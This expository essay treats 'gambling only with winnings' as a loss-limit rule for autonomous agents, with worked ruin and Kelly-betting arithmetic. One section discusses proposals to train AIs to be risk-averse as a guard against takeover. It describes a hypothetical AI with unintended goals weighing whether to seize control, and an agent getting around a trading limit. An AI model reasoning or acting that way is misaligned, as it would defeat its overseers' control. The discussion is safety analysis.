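# Gambling only with winnings as a design rule for autonomous agents

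## What the rule says and what it is meant to prevent

Gambling only with winnings is a rule for limiting losses. A decision-maker who follows it picks a level of wealth to protect, risks only what lies above that level, and stops when nothing is left above it. Casino visitors follow a loose version when they pocket the money they came with and play on with the rest. Pension funds use a stricter, related method called portfolio insurance, which financial economists devised in 1976 after the stock market collapse of 1973–74. The rule could also be used for software agents that place bets, buy things or sign contracts without asking a person each time, since it sets in advance a limit on how much such an agent can cost its owner.

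### The terms

Wealth (W) is everything the agent holds at a given moment, in whatever unit the rule counts. That is usually money, though it could be computing time. The floor (F) is the level of wealth that the agent may not put at risk, and the surplus is whatever lies above it, S = W − F. Exposure is the most the agent could lose on all its open commitments together. The rule is then one line:

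**Exposure may never exceed surplus.**

An agent with wealth of 120 and a floor of 100 has a surplus of 20. It may stake 20 on one bet or 5 on each of four. If it already has 15 riding on a bet that has not settled, it may add at most 5. The rule counts open bets together, so ten on heads and ten on tails of the same coin, at even money, have an exposure of zero, because the winning bet covers the loss on the other. If two bets could both lose, both stakes count in full, however unlikely that is. A commitment that could cost more than its stake, such as a contract with a penalty clause, counts as its largest possible loss. If nobody can put a limit on that loss, the agent may not enter the commitment.

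Portfolio insurers use some of the same words differently. *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance* (Colaneri, Mancinelli and Oliva, 2024) describes a method in which the manager computes the "cushion" (the surplus) and invests a multiple of it in shares. "Exposure" there means the amount invested. With a cushion of 10 and a multiplier of 10, the fund holds 100 in shares. Shares can lose all their value, so by the definition used here the fund's exposure is 100, ten times what the rule allows. The manager relies on being able to sell shares as their price falls.

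### What goes wrong without a floor

Suppose an agent can bet at even money on a coin flip that it wins 60% of the time. Its edge, the expected profit per unit staked, is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, far larger than in any real casino or market. If the agent stakes everything it has, its expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.2. Doing so ten times in a row multiplies its expected wealth by 1.2^10, or about 6.2, and no other way of staking has a higher expectation.

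Staking everything each time also pays off only if the agent wins all ten bets, which has a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The agent ends with 1,024 times its starting wealth in roughly one case in 165 and with nothing in the others, which gives the average of 6.2. Kelly (1956) made the same point in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* about a gambler who bets on inside information. Staking the whole capital every time maximises its expected value, but a gambler who kept doing so "would be broke with probability one". Kelly's remedy was to stake a constant fraction of wealth.

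People do bet this way. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on this coin. The players knew the odds and could keep what they won, up to $250. Eighteen of them staked their whole balance on a single flip at some point, and 28% of the group went bust (finished with under $2). Only 21% reached the maximum. In the experimenters' simulations, 95% of players reached it by staking a constant 10% to 20% of their balance.

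Ruin, meaning a loss after which the agent cannot continue or its owner cannot recover, does not require anything as rash as an all-in bet. Suppose the agent stakes one unit every time, wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. Let r be the chance that it ever falls one unit below where it now stands. Either it loses straight away, with probability q, or it wins and must later fall two units, which has probability r². So r = q + p·r², and the solutions are 1 and q/p. When the bet is favourable the smaller one, q/p, is correct. To lose i units the agent has to fall by one unit i times over, so the chance that it ever does is

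(q/p)^i.

An agent that has a 60% chance of winning each bet and starts with ten units has a (2/3)^10 chance of ruin, or 1.7%. With five units the chance is 13%, and with twenty it is 0.03%. Ruin is much more likely when the edge is smaller. *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk* (Whelan, 2025) shows that an investor who bets 1% of starting wealth on each coin flip, with a 50.5% chance of winning, has a 13.5% chance of losing everything if they never stop. With no edge, an agent that keeps playing indefinitely is certain to be ruined.

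The risk of ruin also depends on how much a win pays, and long shots often ruin investors even when the expected return is positive. Whelan also holds the expected return at 1% per bet and the stake at 1% of starting wealth, has the investor stop after tripling the money, and varies only the payoff. The investor is ruined in 13% of cases when a win pays as much as a loss costs, 34% when it pays twice as much, and 64% when it pays twenty times as much.

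Ruin is even more likely for an agent that has to learn which bets are good. In *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined*, Perotto, Vakili and colleagues (2021) simulated agents that started with ten units and chose among ten coins, with chances of winning from 45% to 55%. An agent that always chose the best coin was still in play after 5,000 rounds in 86% of runs. Agents using four standard learning algorithms survived in 25% to 36% of runs.

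A floor changes this arithmetic in two ways. The i in the formula now counts the units in the surplus, and reaching zero ends the betting instead of ending the agent. When the odds are known and favorable and the stakes are small and steady, the floor has no practical benefit. For example, an agent with 100 units and a floor of 90 that stakes one unit at a time on the 60% coin has a 1.7% chance of eventually falling to 90, where it can no longer take bets it should take. Without the floor, its chance of losing all 100 units would be (2/3)^100, which is effectively zero. The floor is useful because it limits losses in a way that doesn't depend on p. The limit stays the same if the agent has the odds wrong, if it suddenly raises its stakes, or if bets that looked independent all fail at once.

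### The first bet

Taken literally, the rule prevents an agent from ever placing a bet, because an agent that starts with 100 and a floor of 100 has no surplus to stake and so can never win one. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company whose manager wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any point. The paper calls the manager's difficulty "a chicken-and-egg problem". There are four ways to solve it.

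The owner can grant a seed allowance, which is surplus handed over at the start. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper about using a market of simulated traders to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, contains an exact version of this. A subroutine called Budgeter gives a trader a starting budget b. Each day, it compares what the trader has left, including the value of everything bought so far, with what the day's trade could lose in every state of the world still consistent with what is known. If the trade would overspend the budget in any of those states, Budgeter shrinks it until it would not. Budgeter leaves a trader's trades unchanged if they would never have lost more than b.

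The ruin formula gives a first estimate of how big the seed should be. An agent that starts with ten units, bets one unit at a time and has a 60% chance of winning each bet will lose the whole seed 1.7% of the time. An agent with a 50.5% chance of winning each bet needs about 203 units to keep the risk that low.

An agent with riskless income can stake that instead. This is how portfolio insurance gets its first cushion. Colaneri and colleagues set the floor at the present value of the guarantee. To promise an amount G at a date T, the manager needs only G·e^(−r(T−t)) at time t, where r is the riskless interest rate. If the promise is to return 100 in ten years and r is 3.5%, the floor on the first day is 70.5 and the manager can risk the other 29.5, which is the cushion. For a one-year guarantee, the cushion is only 3.4. By risking it, the investor gives up interest that was certain. The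 promise also covers only the final date, so the account may hold well under 100 during the first year.

For some agents, the safe option is a baseline, a known and acceptable way of acting to which the agent can always return, such as a company's existing website. Whatever the baseline earns above the floor becomes surplus, which the agent can use to try something else.

The last option is to set the floor below the starting capital, for example at 95 out of 100. This is arithmetically the same as a seed allowance of 5, but here the owner openly accepts that some of the original capital may be lost. In both cases the agent makes its first bets with somebody's capital, and the phrase "only with winnings" becomes accurate later, if those bets succeed.

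Keeping an agent above a floor can reduce its earnings. The usual measure of this loss is regret, the difference between what the best fixed choice would have earned and what the agent earned. An agent that never leaves its baseline is safe, but its regret grows with every round in which something better was available. Perotto and colleagues add a second term for the earnings an agent misses because ruin ended its play, so their measure counts losses from both too much caution and too little.

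### Stake limits, spending caps and stop-losses

Several familiar controls resemble the rule closely enough that an owner might think one of them does the same job.

A limit on each bet restricts how fast an agent can lose but not how much, so the agent can still lose everything it has. Britain now has such a limit for online slot machines. According to the law firm Wiggin, it is £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24. Twenty losing bets at £5 cost £100, whether they are placed one after another or all at once.

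A fixed spending cap limits the total but doesn't depend on results. An agent capped at 10 a week may spend 10 whether it has turned 100 into 500 or fallen to 40. A cap also changes which bets are sensible. Kelly closes his paper with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. Each week, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. The all-in betting that would destroy a bankroll is right for him because he gets another dollar next week whether he wins or loses.

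Loss limits are closer to the rule. Britain's Gambling Commission, in its technical standards for online operators, separates limits on the amount staked from limits on losses, which the operator calculates by subtracting winnings from stakes over a set period. Within one period, a loss limit sets a floor at starting wealth minus the limit, but the limit renews when the period ends. With a loss limit of 10 a month, an agent can go from 100 to nothing in ten months, while an agent with a permanent floor of 90 would have stopped after the first month.

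A stop-loss is an instruction to sell once the price has fallen to a chosen level. It acts after the loss has begun, and it needs a buyer. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, warns investors that a stop price does not guarantee the price they will get. Once the market reaches the stop price, the broker sells at whatever price is available, and in a fast market an investor with a stop at $50 may receive much less. The rule of gambling only with winnings applies earlier, when the agent commits to a bet. If the worst possible loss already fits inside the agent's surplus, the agent does not have to exit in time to stay within it.

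Portfolio insurance with a high multiplier has the weakness of a stop-loss. With a multiplier of 10, a 10% fall before the manager can trade removes the whole cushion, a danger practitioners call gap risk. Colaneri and colleagues ran the strategy with that multiplier on the S&P 500 index from 2006 to 2013. In the collapse of 2008, its value fell below the floor. The strategy then moved everything into the riskless asset, as designed, and stayed there while the index recovered from 2009 onwards.

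### How firmly the floor holds

So "the agent keeps a floor" can mean quite different things. Three versions are in use:

- Never below the floor: with probability 1, W ≥ F at every moment.
- Rarely below it: with probability at least 1 − δ, W ≥ F throughout, for some small δ such as 1%.
- Not below it on average: the expected value of W is at least F.

Engineers who build learning robots make similar distinctions. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks hard constraints above probabilistic ones and places limits on an expected total in the lowest class, where the designer only encourages safety.

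The average version of the rule, which only keeps expected wealth above the floor, is much weaker than it sounds. An agent whose floor is its starting capital can stake everything on the 60% coin ten times in a row, because its expected wealth rises with each bet and ends at 6.2 times the start. It also has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing, so the rule doesn't protect an owner whose money is all with one agent. An owner with a thousand such agents, each betting a small sum on its own coin, might be content, because about six of them will return 1,024 times their stake.

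A rule that allows breaches only "rarely" must specify the period it covers. Brunke and colleagues define their probabilistic level step by step, so that the constraint holds with a given probability at each moment. If an agent has a 99% chance of staying above its floor on each of 250 days, and the days are independent, it has only an 8% chance of getting through all of them without a breach. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list a joint version that covers the whole run. They also note that the chance of any breach during the run is at most the expected number of breaches, so a designer who can keep the expected number to 0.01 keeps the chance of any breach to at most 1%.

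Because the rule says "never", the agent has to keep track of its surplus. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows why with an example. An agent can go left, which earns a reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. Its total damage must never exceed a fixed allowance. The best plan is to go left until the allowance runs out and then go right. An agent that sees only its position can't follow this plan, because its position looks the same every time. Its only safe policy is to go right at once, which earns the least. If it can also see how much of the allowance remains, it can follow the best plan. Surplus is that remaining allowance, except that winnings can add to it.

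Methods for keeping a floor differ in the strength of their guarantees. Portfolio insurance guarantees that the portfolio never falls below the floor if trading is continuous and prices do not jump, but the guarantee is weaker in a real market. Wu and colleagues' website algorithms keep to their limit with high probability or, in another variant, in expectation. Ganzfried and Sandholm devised ways to exploit a weak opponent in repeated games without risking the value of the game, which is what a player can secure against the best possible opponent. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes these methods as protecting that value in expectation, so a player who uses them can still lose heavily on a given night.

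The rule ensures that an agent never loses what it started with, but only if the agent has correctly worked out the most it could lose. This is easy for a bet with a fixed stake, but the worst loss may have no clear limit when an agent signs contracts or changes other people's data. An owner who lets the agent act anyway can at best expect such losses to be rare.

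## Deciding whether winnings should be treated differently from capital

A floor has to sit at some level, and the phrase "only with winnings" puts it at the amount the agent started with. There is a simple argument that this is a mistake:

1. Money is interchangeable. A dollar that the agent won buys exactly what a dollar of its original capital buys.
2. A choice should depend only on what the agent has now and on what could happen next.
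3. So it makes no difference where the money came from, and a rule that allows a bet with winnings should allow the same bet with capital.

### Two agents with 1,200 each

Suppose Agent A started with 1,000 and has won 200, while Agent B started with 1,200 and has not bet yet. Each agent's floor is its starting capital. Each can bet 100 at even money on a coin that wins 60% of the time. The rule lets A accept but makes B refuse, because B's recorded starting capital is higher. B therefore gives up an expected profit of 20, even though the bet would leave either agent with 1,300 or 1,100, with the same probabilities.

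An owner can also change what the rule allows without changing anything else. If A's owner closes the account and reopens it the next day with the same 1,200, the winnings become capital and A has to stop. What the rule allows also depends on how many agents share an account. If one agent has won 200 and another has lost 200, their owner has won nothing overall, but the rule still lets the winning agent stake 200 if they have separate accounts.

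The first premise is hard to dispute, apart from oddities such as taxes on gains. The second also seems right, but "what could happen next" includes both what happens to an agent that runs short of money and how good the agent's bets are, which its past results may help to show. So the argument works against a floor that has no basis except the starting balance, and an owner who wants to keep the floor there needs some other reason.

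### What people do after a gain

People often treat winnings differently. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) offered business students a series of bets for real money. After winning $30, 70% accepted a coin flip to win or lose $9, compared with only 40% after losing $30. The $60 difference in wealth is too small to explain much of the gap. Thaler and Johnson called the greater willingness to take risks after a gain the house-money effect, after gamblers' name for money won from the casino. They argued that it occurs because a loss hurts less when a person can think of it as giving back part of a gain.

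They also found that people who are behind like bets that could bring them back to even. After losing $30, 60% of the students preferred a one-in-three chance of winning $30 to a certain $10, although the two are worth about the same on average.

The house-money effect does not appear everywhere. In *How Do Prior Outcomes Affect Risk Attitude?*, Martin Weber and Heiko Zuchel (2005) presented a decision to some people as a two-stage betting game and to others as managing a portfolio. Those in the betting game took more risk after gains, while those with portfolios took more risk after losses. *Testing the House Money & Break Even Effects on Blackjack Players*, a study of gamblers in Las Vegas, criticises the 1990 evidence for relying on hypothetical surveys and small laboratory experiments. Lambrecht's paper on poker, *More skill, less bias?* (2023), treats both the house-money effect and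 loss chasing as well known, and cites recent work that traces them to dynamic inconsistency, in which gamblers make a plan and then depart from it.

People's habit of risking more after a gain doesn't show that a designer should adopt the rule, and the rule isn't wrong just because it resembles a bias. The house-money effect changes how much risk someone wants to take, whereas the rule sets a maximum and leaves the agent free to bet less. Someone who has lost their winnings may keep betting to get them back, and the rule stops an agent at that point. If gamblers abandon their own plans, a limit enforced by someone else could protect them from the bias. Language models trained on human writing may have picked up the same habits.

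### Money the agent needs

One reason to protect some wealth is that the agent, or its owner, needs it. Suppose A and B must each pay a bill of 1,000 at the end of the month and will have to shut down if they can't. Money below 1,000 is worth more to them than money above it, so a floor of 1,000 makes sense for both. The objection does not apply to this floor, because the floor depends only on a future expense and treats the two agents alike, leaving each with a surplus of 200.

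But this rule no longer depends on winnings. B may now stake 200 that it never won, and if the bill were 1,150, A could stake only 50, although it has won 200. The floor equals the starting capital only when the owner started the agent with exactly what it needs.

A need for money can also be a reason to gamble. Suppose an agent has 900 and owes 1,000 tomorrow. It is already below its floor, so the rule forbids every bet, and without other income it is certain to fail. If it were allowed to bet on the 60% coin, it could stake 100, then 200 if it lost, then 400 if it lost again. A win at any stage would bring it to exactly 1,000, so it would have a 93.6% chance of paying the bill, failing only if it lost all three bets. An owner who justifies the floor as a way to help the agent survive should therefore specify what the agent may do once it falls below the floor.

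Most needs also have a less sharp threshold. A business that falls from 1,000 to 990 usually has to postpone something rather than close. The utility functions that produce a hard floor, which the agent may never cross, make losing the first unit below it outweigh any possible gain. This is a reasonable way to model a legal minimum or a debt that triggers bankruptcy, but a poor way to model a comfortable reserve.

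### Money in someone else's hands

An owner may want a floor because the agent is making the bets and the owner often can't check its estimates of the odds. A floor doesn't depend on those estimates, so it could be worth having even if a perfectly informed owner betting their own money wouldn't want one. In that case, B's missed profit of 20 is part of what the owner gives up to avoid having to trust B.

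However, this is a reason to limit losses, and it doesn't explain why winnings should have less protection than capital. The winnings belong to the owner too. Suppose the owner gives an agent 1,000, decides that losing 100 would be tolerable, and sets the floor at 900. The agent wins 200. If it then loses everything above the floor, the owner will have lost 300 that they could have withdrawn. An owner who can't bear to lose more than 100 should raise the floor to 1,100 after the win. The original floor suits an owner who has to account only for the 1,000, such as a manager with a fixed budget.

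Winnings do differ from capital in one arrangement, where the firm that runs the agent takes a share of profits but pays nothing towards losses. Suppose its share is 20% of any profit above 1,000. At 1,000, with a floor of 900, the firm gains on average from staking 100 on any even-money bet, because it gets 20 if the bet wins and loses nothing if it fails. It would gain even from a coin that wins 45% of the time, on which the owner would lose an average of 10 before paying any fee. At 1,200, the firm is due a fee of 40. If it stakes 200, that fee will either double to 80 or fall to nothing, so the firm, like the owner, gains on average only if the coin wins more than half the time. The owner therefore has good reason to allow freer betting with winnings, because the firm shares the loss when it bets them and doesn't when it bets capital.

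This depends on the firm responding to its fee. It doesn't apply to an agent that gets nothing from its profits, or to one that simply misjudges the odds.

### Winnings as evidence of skill

A and B hold the same amount of money, but only A has a record. If that record suggests that A's future bets will be better, the two agents have different prospects, and an owner may treat them differently under the second premise.

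How much difference should the record make? Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that an agent wins 60% of its even-money bets or only 45%. The agent then wins 7 out of 10. An agent with the 60% win rate is more likely to produce this record by a factor of

(0.60/0.45)^7 × (0.40/0.55)^3 ≈ 2.88.

The odds that the agent is the better kind therefore move from 1:1 to 2.88:1, a probability of about 74%. The owner should now expect it to win about 56% of its bets, up from 52.5%. There is still about one chance in four that the agent loses money in the long run. For the owner to be 95% confident that it is the better kind, the agent would need a record of something like 39 wins in 65 bets.

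The conclusion also depends heavily on the owner's starting view. If only one agent in ten is the better kind, 7 wins in 10 bets raise the probability that this agent is the better kind to 24%. Its expected win rate is then 48.6%. The next even-money bet therefore loses on average, so the owner should stop the agent even though it has won money.

Owners who try many agents and keep the winners may also end up giving more money to agents that are merely lucky. An agent that wins 45% of its bets has about a 10% chance of winning at least 7 out of 10. If an owner starts twenty such agents, each betting independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will do that well.

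Even when a record is good evidence, the amount won is a poor summary of it. Each agent in the table has won 200, and the owner began with even odds about each one.

| Record | Stake per bet | Probability that the agent wins 60% of its bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 win in 1 | 200 | 57% |
| 7 wins in 10 | 50 | 74% |
| 52 wins in 100 | 50 | 42% |

All three agents have the same surplus, so the rule lets them risk the same amount. Yet the owner is now less confident in the agent that made 100 bets than before it started, because a 52% win rate is closer to what the weaker kind of agent would achieve. The agent that bet once matched the surplus of the one that won 7 out of 10 mainly because it staked four times as much per bet.

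Withdrawing money also doesn't change the evidence of an agent's skill. If A's owner withdraws the 200, A's record is as good as before, but the rule no longer lets it bet. An owner who cares about skill should base the agent's loss limit on the number of bets, the odds and the results, since the account balance leaves out most of this information.

### Training the agent to be cautious

A developer could train an agent to dislike risk instead of limiting it from outside. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes this as a safeguard against AI takeover. They imagine an AI that has goals its developers didn't intend and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing control of everything. If it cares only about its expected resources, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. If it values extra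 resources less the more it has, a small payment could be enough.

Their preferred version is called constant absolute risk aversion. The AI values wealth w, in dollars, at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α means more caution. With α = 0.01, it would take a certain $39 over a half chance of $100, but it would refuse a certain $37. It would also prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, because its utility can never rise above 1 and $394 already brings it most of the way there.

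An agent like this meets the objection that money is interchangeable. On the 60% coin its best stake is ln(1.5)/(2α), or about $20, and it refuses any stake above about $40. These amounts are the same for A, for B, and for an agent with a million dollars. Forethought counts this as an advantage because the AI doesn't take bigger risks as it gets richer. Under the rule of gambling only with winnings, the permitted stake grows with the agent's wealth if the floor stays fixed, so an agent that has turned $1,000 into $10,000 may stake $9,000 on one flip.

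This caution can make the agent miss favorable bets, because if it refuses one bet, it will also refuse any number of independent bets like it taken together. With α = 0.01, it would turn down a package of a hundred $100 bets on the 60% coin, although the package has an expected profit of $2,000 and only about a 2% chance of losing money. Making α larger can also make the agent less safe, since a very cautious agent might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

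Risk aversion also does not limit total losses. Suppose the agent thinks its coin wins 60% of the time, but the true figure is 45%. It will keep making cautious $20 bets and lose an average of $2 on each. If it never corrects its estimate, $1,200 will last about 600 bets on average. A floor of $1,000 would stop it after it lost $200.

The proposal is meant to make an AI cautious with its own resources, not to protect its owner's money. The owner may want it to take more risk on their behalf. Thornley and MacAskill compare the AI to a hedge fund trader, who is usually careful with personal wealth but whose bonus encourages bolder trades with the fund's money. So a developer could train an AI exactly as they recommend and still need a limit on its trading account. That limit wouldn't stop an agent that found a way around it, but risk aversion might make the agent less inclined to try.

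Critics doubt that the training would work on a superintelligent AI. Michael Dickens, commenting on Thornley and MacAskill's essay on the EA Forum, pointed out that nobody knows how to give such an AI any particular set of preferences. He found it odd to expect that developers would fail to stop an AI from wanting to fill the universe with paperclips but would succeed in making it risk-averse in pursuing that goal. Thornley replied that he was also unsure, but that the chances of success were high enough to make the idea worth pursuing. He and MacAskill argue in the essay that risk aversion is an easier target than good values, because many degrees of it would do and a trainer can calculate which of two gambles the AI should have chosen.

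Another commenter, Ryan, suggested that risk-seeking AIs might be preferable because they might attempt a takeover while it was still very likely to fail, and so reveal the danger, whereas cautious ones might wait. Thornley answered that an AI would try only if it had some real chance of success, and that developers could pay a risk-averse AI to reveal its goals without that risk. This disagreement about takeover has little bearing on an agent with a modest trading account. Dickens's doubt matters in both cases, since a trained preference gives no protection if the agent drops it in an unfamiliar situation.

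Experiments so far give mixed results. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and then tested it on astronomically large ones. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to around 70%. That is a large change, but a model that still gambles about 30% of the time can't be relied on to protect anything its owner must not lose.

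In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing the desired character instead. They wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" into a model's instructions, and trained a second copy to behave the same way without those instructions. The two models from Google's Gemma family learned the character readily, and the two from the Qwen family learned it much less well. One Gemma model became too cautious, refusing favourable gambles it should have taken. All four became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which nobody had intended.

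Ordinary training may also change an agent's attitude to risk. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse, even when prompts encouraged risk-taking. An owner may therefore start with an agent that is too risk-averse to use its surplus well, and a floor will not correct that.

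The most telling result for choosing between training and an outside limit comes from Dhoot and colleagues' test of models that had learned caution from worked examples with a fixed menu of options. When the researchers removed the menu and let the models divide a budget freely, the models often put the whole budget on the gamble. An outside limit on exposure would have capped the stake.

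## Sizing a bet when the odds are known

A limit on exposure caps an agent's stake, usually at far more than the agent should bet. An agent with a surplus of 200 is allowed to put all of it on one flip of the 60% coin, but it then has a 40% chance of never betting again. Kelly's method gives a smaller stake and needs only one change to work with a floor.

### Kelly's fraction

Suppose an agent stakes the same fraction f of its wealth on every flip of a coin, at even money. It wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. Each win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f, so after w wins and l losses its wealth is

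W₀ · (1 + f)^w · (1 − f)^l.

The order of wins and losses makes no difference. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of bets gives the average growth per bet. In a long run the share of wins settles at p, so the growth rate settles at

g(f) = p·ln(1 + f) + q·ln(1 − f).

The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero, at p/(1 + f) = q/(1 − f), which gives f = p − q. For the 60% coin, the Kelly fraction is 20% of wealth. At that fraction, the growth rate is 0.6·ln 1.2 + 0.4·ln 0.8, or about 0.020 per bet, and wealth typically doubles in 34 bets.

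Doubling the stake to 40% makes the growth rate slightly negative, at −0.0024. Each bet still has an expected profit of 8% of wealth, but one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, compared with 0.96 at the Kelly stake, and the extra wins no longer make up for that drop. The break-even stake is about 39%.

A smaller edge leaves less room for error. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, considers a coin that wins 53% of the time. The best stake is 6% of wealth, which doubles the money in about 385 bets. Anyone who keeps staking more than about 12% will see their wealth shrink towards zero, even though every bet is in their favour.

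If a win pays b units for each unit staked, the same calculation gives

f = (bp − q)/b,

which is the edge divided by the odds. Long shots therefore call for small stakes. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, lists five bets that all have an edge of 14%. The Kelly stake is 14% of wealth when a win pays even money and only 2.8% when it pays five to one.

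Investors often size a bet with a shortcut, dividing the average return by its variance. This works well for small, frequent gains and losses but badly for rare, large ones. *On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) gives the example of a bet that gains 15% with probability 0.95 and loses 95% with probability 0.05. The shortcut gives a stake larger than the whole account. Staking even the whole account shrinks wealth by about 1.7% per bet, while the correct stake of two-thirds grows it by about 4%. An agent that buys things or signs contracts is likely to face bets with many small gains and an occasional disaster, so it should use the exact formula.

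Kelly showed that someone who uses the best fraction will, with probability 1, eventually get ahead of anyone who uses a different fixed fraction and stay ahead. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (Algoet and Cover, 1988) extended this result to changing odds. At each step the investor maximises the expected logarithm of the return, given everything known so far, and the proof puts no restriction on how the market behaves.

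### Staking a fraction of the surplus

A Kelly bettor with wealth W maximises the expected value of log W. An agent with a floor F can maximise the expected value of log(W − F) instead. This logarithm goes to minus infinity as wealth approaches the floor, so the agent will never choose a stake that could take it there.

The solution needs no new mathematics. A bet that adds x to wealth or takes x away does the same to the surplus, since the floor stays put. So the problem is Kelly's with S in place of W, and the best stake is

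(p − q) × (W − F).

An agent with wealth of 1,000 and a floor of 800 has a surplus of 200, and should stake 40 on the 60% coin. If it wins, its surplus is 240 and the next stake is 48. If it loses, its surplus is 160 and the next stake is 32.

Nielsen (2013), in *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule*, reached the same answer for a fund that can trade continuously. The fund applies the Kelly fraction, the part of its money that Kelly's method would put into risky assets, to only the capital above the floor. Nielsen points out that this is portfolio insurance with the Kelly fraction as the multiplier. The multiplier is 0.2 for the coin, so exposure is always well within the surplus, but for shares it can exceed 1. If shares return 5% a year more than cash and their volatility is 16%, the Kelly fraction is 0.05/0.16², or about 1.95, and the fund would hold shares worth nearly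 twice its surplus. Because of gap risk, an agent that gambles only with its winnings has to cap the multiplier at 1.

The agent with 1,000 has about a 1% chance of losing its first five bets. If it does, its surplus falls to 200 × 0.8⁵ = 65.5 and its wealth to 865.5. The next stake is 13. Six wins in a row would then raise the surplus only to 196.

If wins come at the expected rate, the surplus grows from 200 to 1,000 in about 80 bets, because ln 5 divided by 0.0201 is 80. This is the median outcome, with 48 wins, but results vary widely. With 44 wins, the agent would end with a surplus of 198, slightly less than it started with. The chance of doing no better than this is about one in five.

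The floor also sets the agent back by those 80 bets. Without a floor, the agent would apply the Kelly fraction to 1,000 from the start, and its wealth would always be five times the surplus it has with one. The agent stays about 80 bets behind, but its long-run growth rate is the same. Cherny and Obłój (2013) proved this for a wide class of markets, goals and floors in *Optimal portfolios of a long-term investor with floor or drawdown constraints*. Their investor sets aside enough to secure the floor and invests the rest as if there were no floor. The result holds for an investor with unlimited time, so it offers little reassurance to an owner who plans to close the account after 50 bets.

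### Betting less than Kelly without a floor

Many gamblers who find Kelly's stakes too large use fractional Kelly, staking a fixed share of what the formula gives. On the 60% coin, half Kelly is a stake of 10% of wealth. Its growth rate is 0.015, three-quarters of the rate at full Kelly.

Half Kelly also makes deep losses much less likely. With full Kelly stakes on this coin, the expected value of 1/W stays the same from one bet to the next, because 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. If wealth fell to a tenth of its starting value, 1/W would be ten times as large. The chance of that is at most one in ten, because otherwise the expected value of 1/W would have risen. In general, the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting wealth is at most x. For half Kelly, the same argument with 1/W³ shows that the chance is at most x³. The limit on the chance of ever losing half the money drops from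 50% to 12.5%.

A fractional Kelly agent can start with the same stake as an agent with a floor. For an agent with 1,000, a stake of 40 is 4% of wealth, or one-fifth of the full Kelly stake. The table compares the wealth of these two agents and a full Kelly agent on the 60% coin. The last two columns assume that exactly 60% of bets win.

| Method | First stake | After 5 losses | After 10 losses | After 80 typical bets | After 200 typical bets |
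|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly on wealth | 200 | 328 | 107 | 5,007 | 56,100 |
| One-fifth Kelly on wealth | 40 | 815 | 665 | 1,779 | 4,224 |
| Full Kelly on surplus, floor 800 | 40 | 866 | 821 | 1,801 | 12,020 |

For the first 80 bets, the two cautious agents do about equally well with average luck. After a bad start, the fractional agent falls below 800 on its sixth straight loss and keeps betting, while the agent with a floor cuts its stakes and stays above 800. After a good start, the agent with a floor bets more boldly because its surplus has become a larger share of its wealth. At 1,800, it stakes 200 on the next flip, while the fractional agent stakes 72. An owner who wants the agent with a floor to stay cautious as it gets richer would have to raise the floor or reduce the fraction of its surplus that it stakes.

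An agent with no floor on its wealth can lose nearly all of it, even when every bet has a positive edge. In a simulation that Ziemba describes, gamblers began with 1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an edge of 14%. Over 1,000 runs, the median final wealth was 17,269 with full Kelly and 8,043 with half Kelly. The worst result was 18 with full Kelly and 145 with half Kelly. Gamblers finished with 1,000 or less in 130 runs with full Kelly and 46 with half Kelly.

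Surplus follows the same arithmetic, so these figures can be rescaled for an agent with a floor of 800 that stakes full Kelly on its surplus of 200. Its worst result would have been 803.6, the floor plus a surplus of 3.6, compared with 145 for the half Kelly gambler. Its median would have been 4,254, roughly half the half Kelly gambler's.

An agent can also combine a floor with a fraction by staking half the Kelly fraction of the surplus. The first stake would then be 20 instead of 40.

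Two bets that settle at the same time need slightly smaller stakes than two in succession. For two independent 60% coins, the best stake is 19.2% of surplus on each, or 38.5% in total. If both bets depend on the same event, they are one bet, and the total should be 20%. An agent that treats its open commitments as independent when they are not can stake almost twice what it should, which brings its growth rate close to zero.

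### The dead zone above the floor

The floor limits the agent's losses but slows its recovery after a losing run. Ten losses leave the agent with a surplus of 21.5 and a stake of 4.3, and at its typical growth rate it needs 111 bets to bring the surplus back to 200. The one-fifth Kelly agent loses almost twice as much money over the same ten bets, but it is still staking 27 and needs only about 57 bets to recover.

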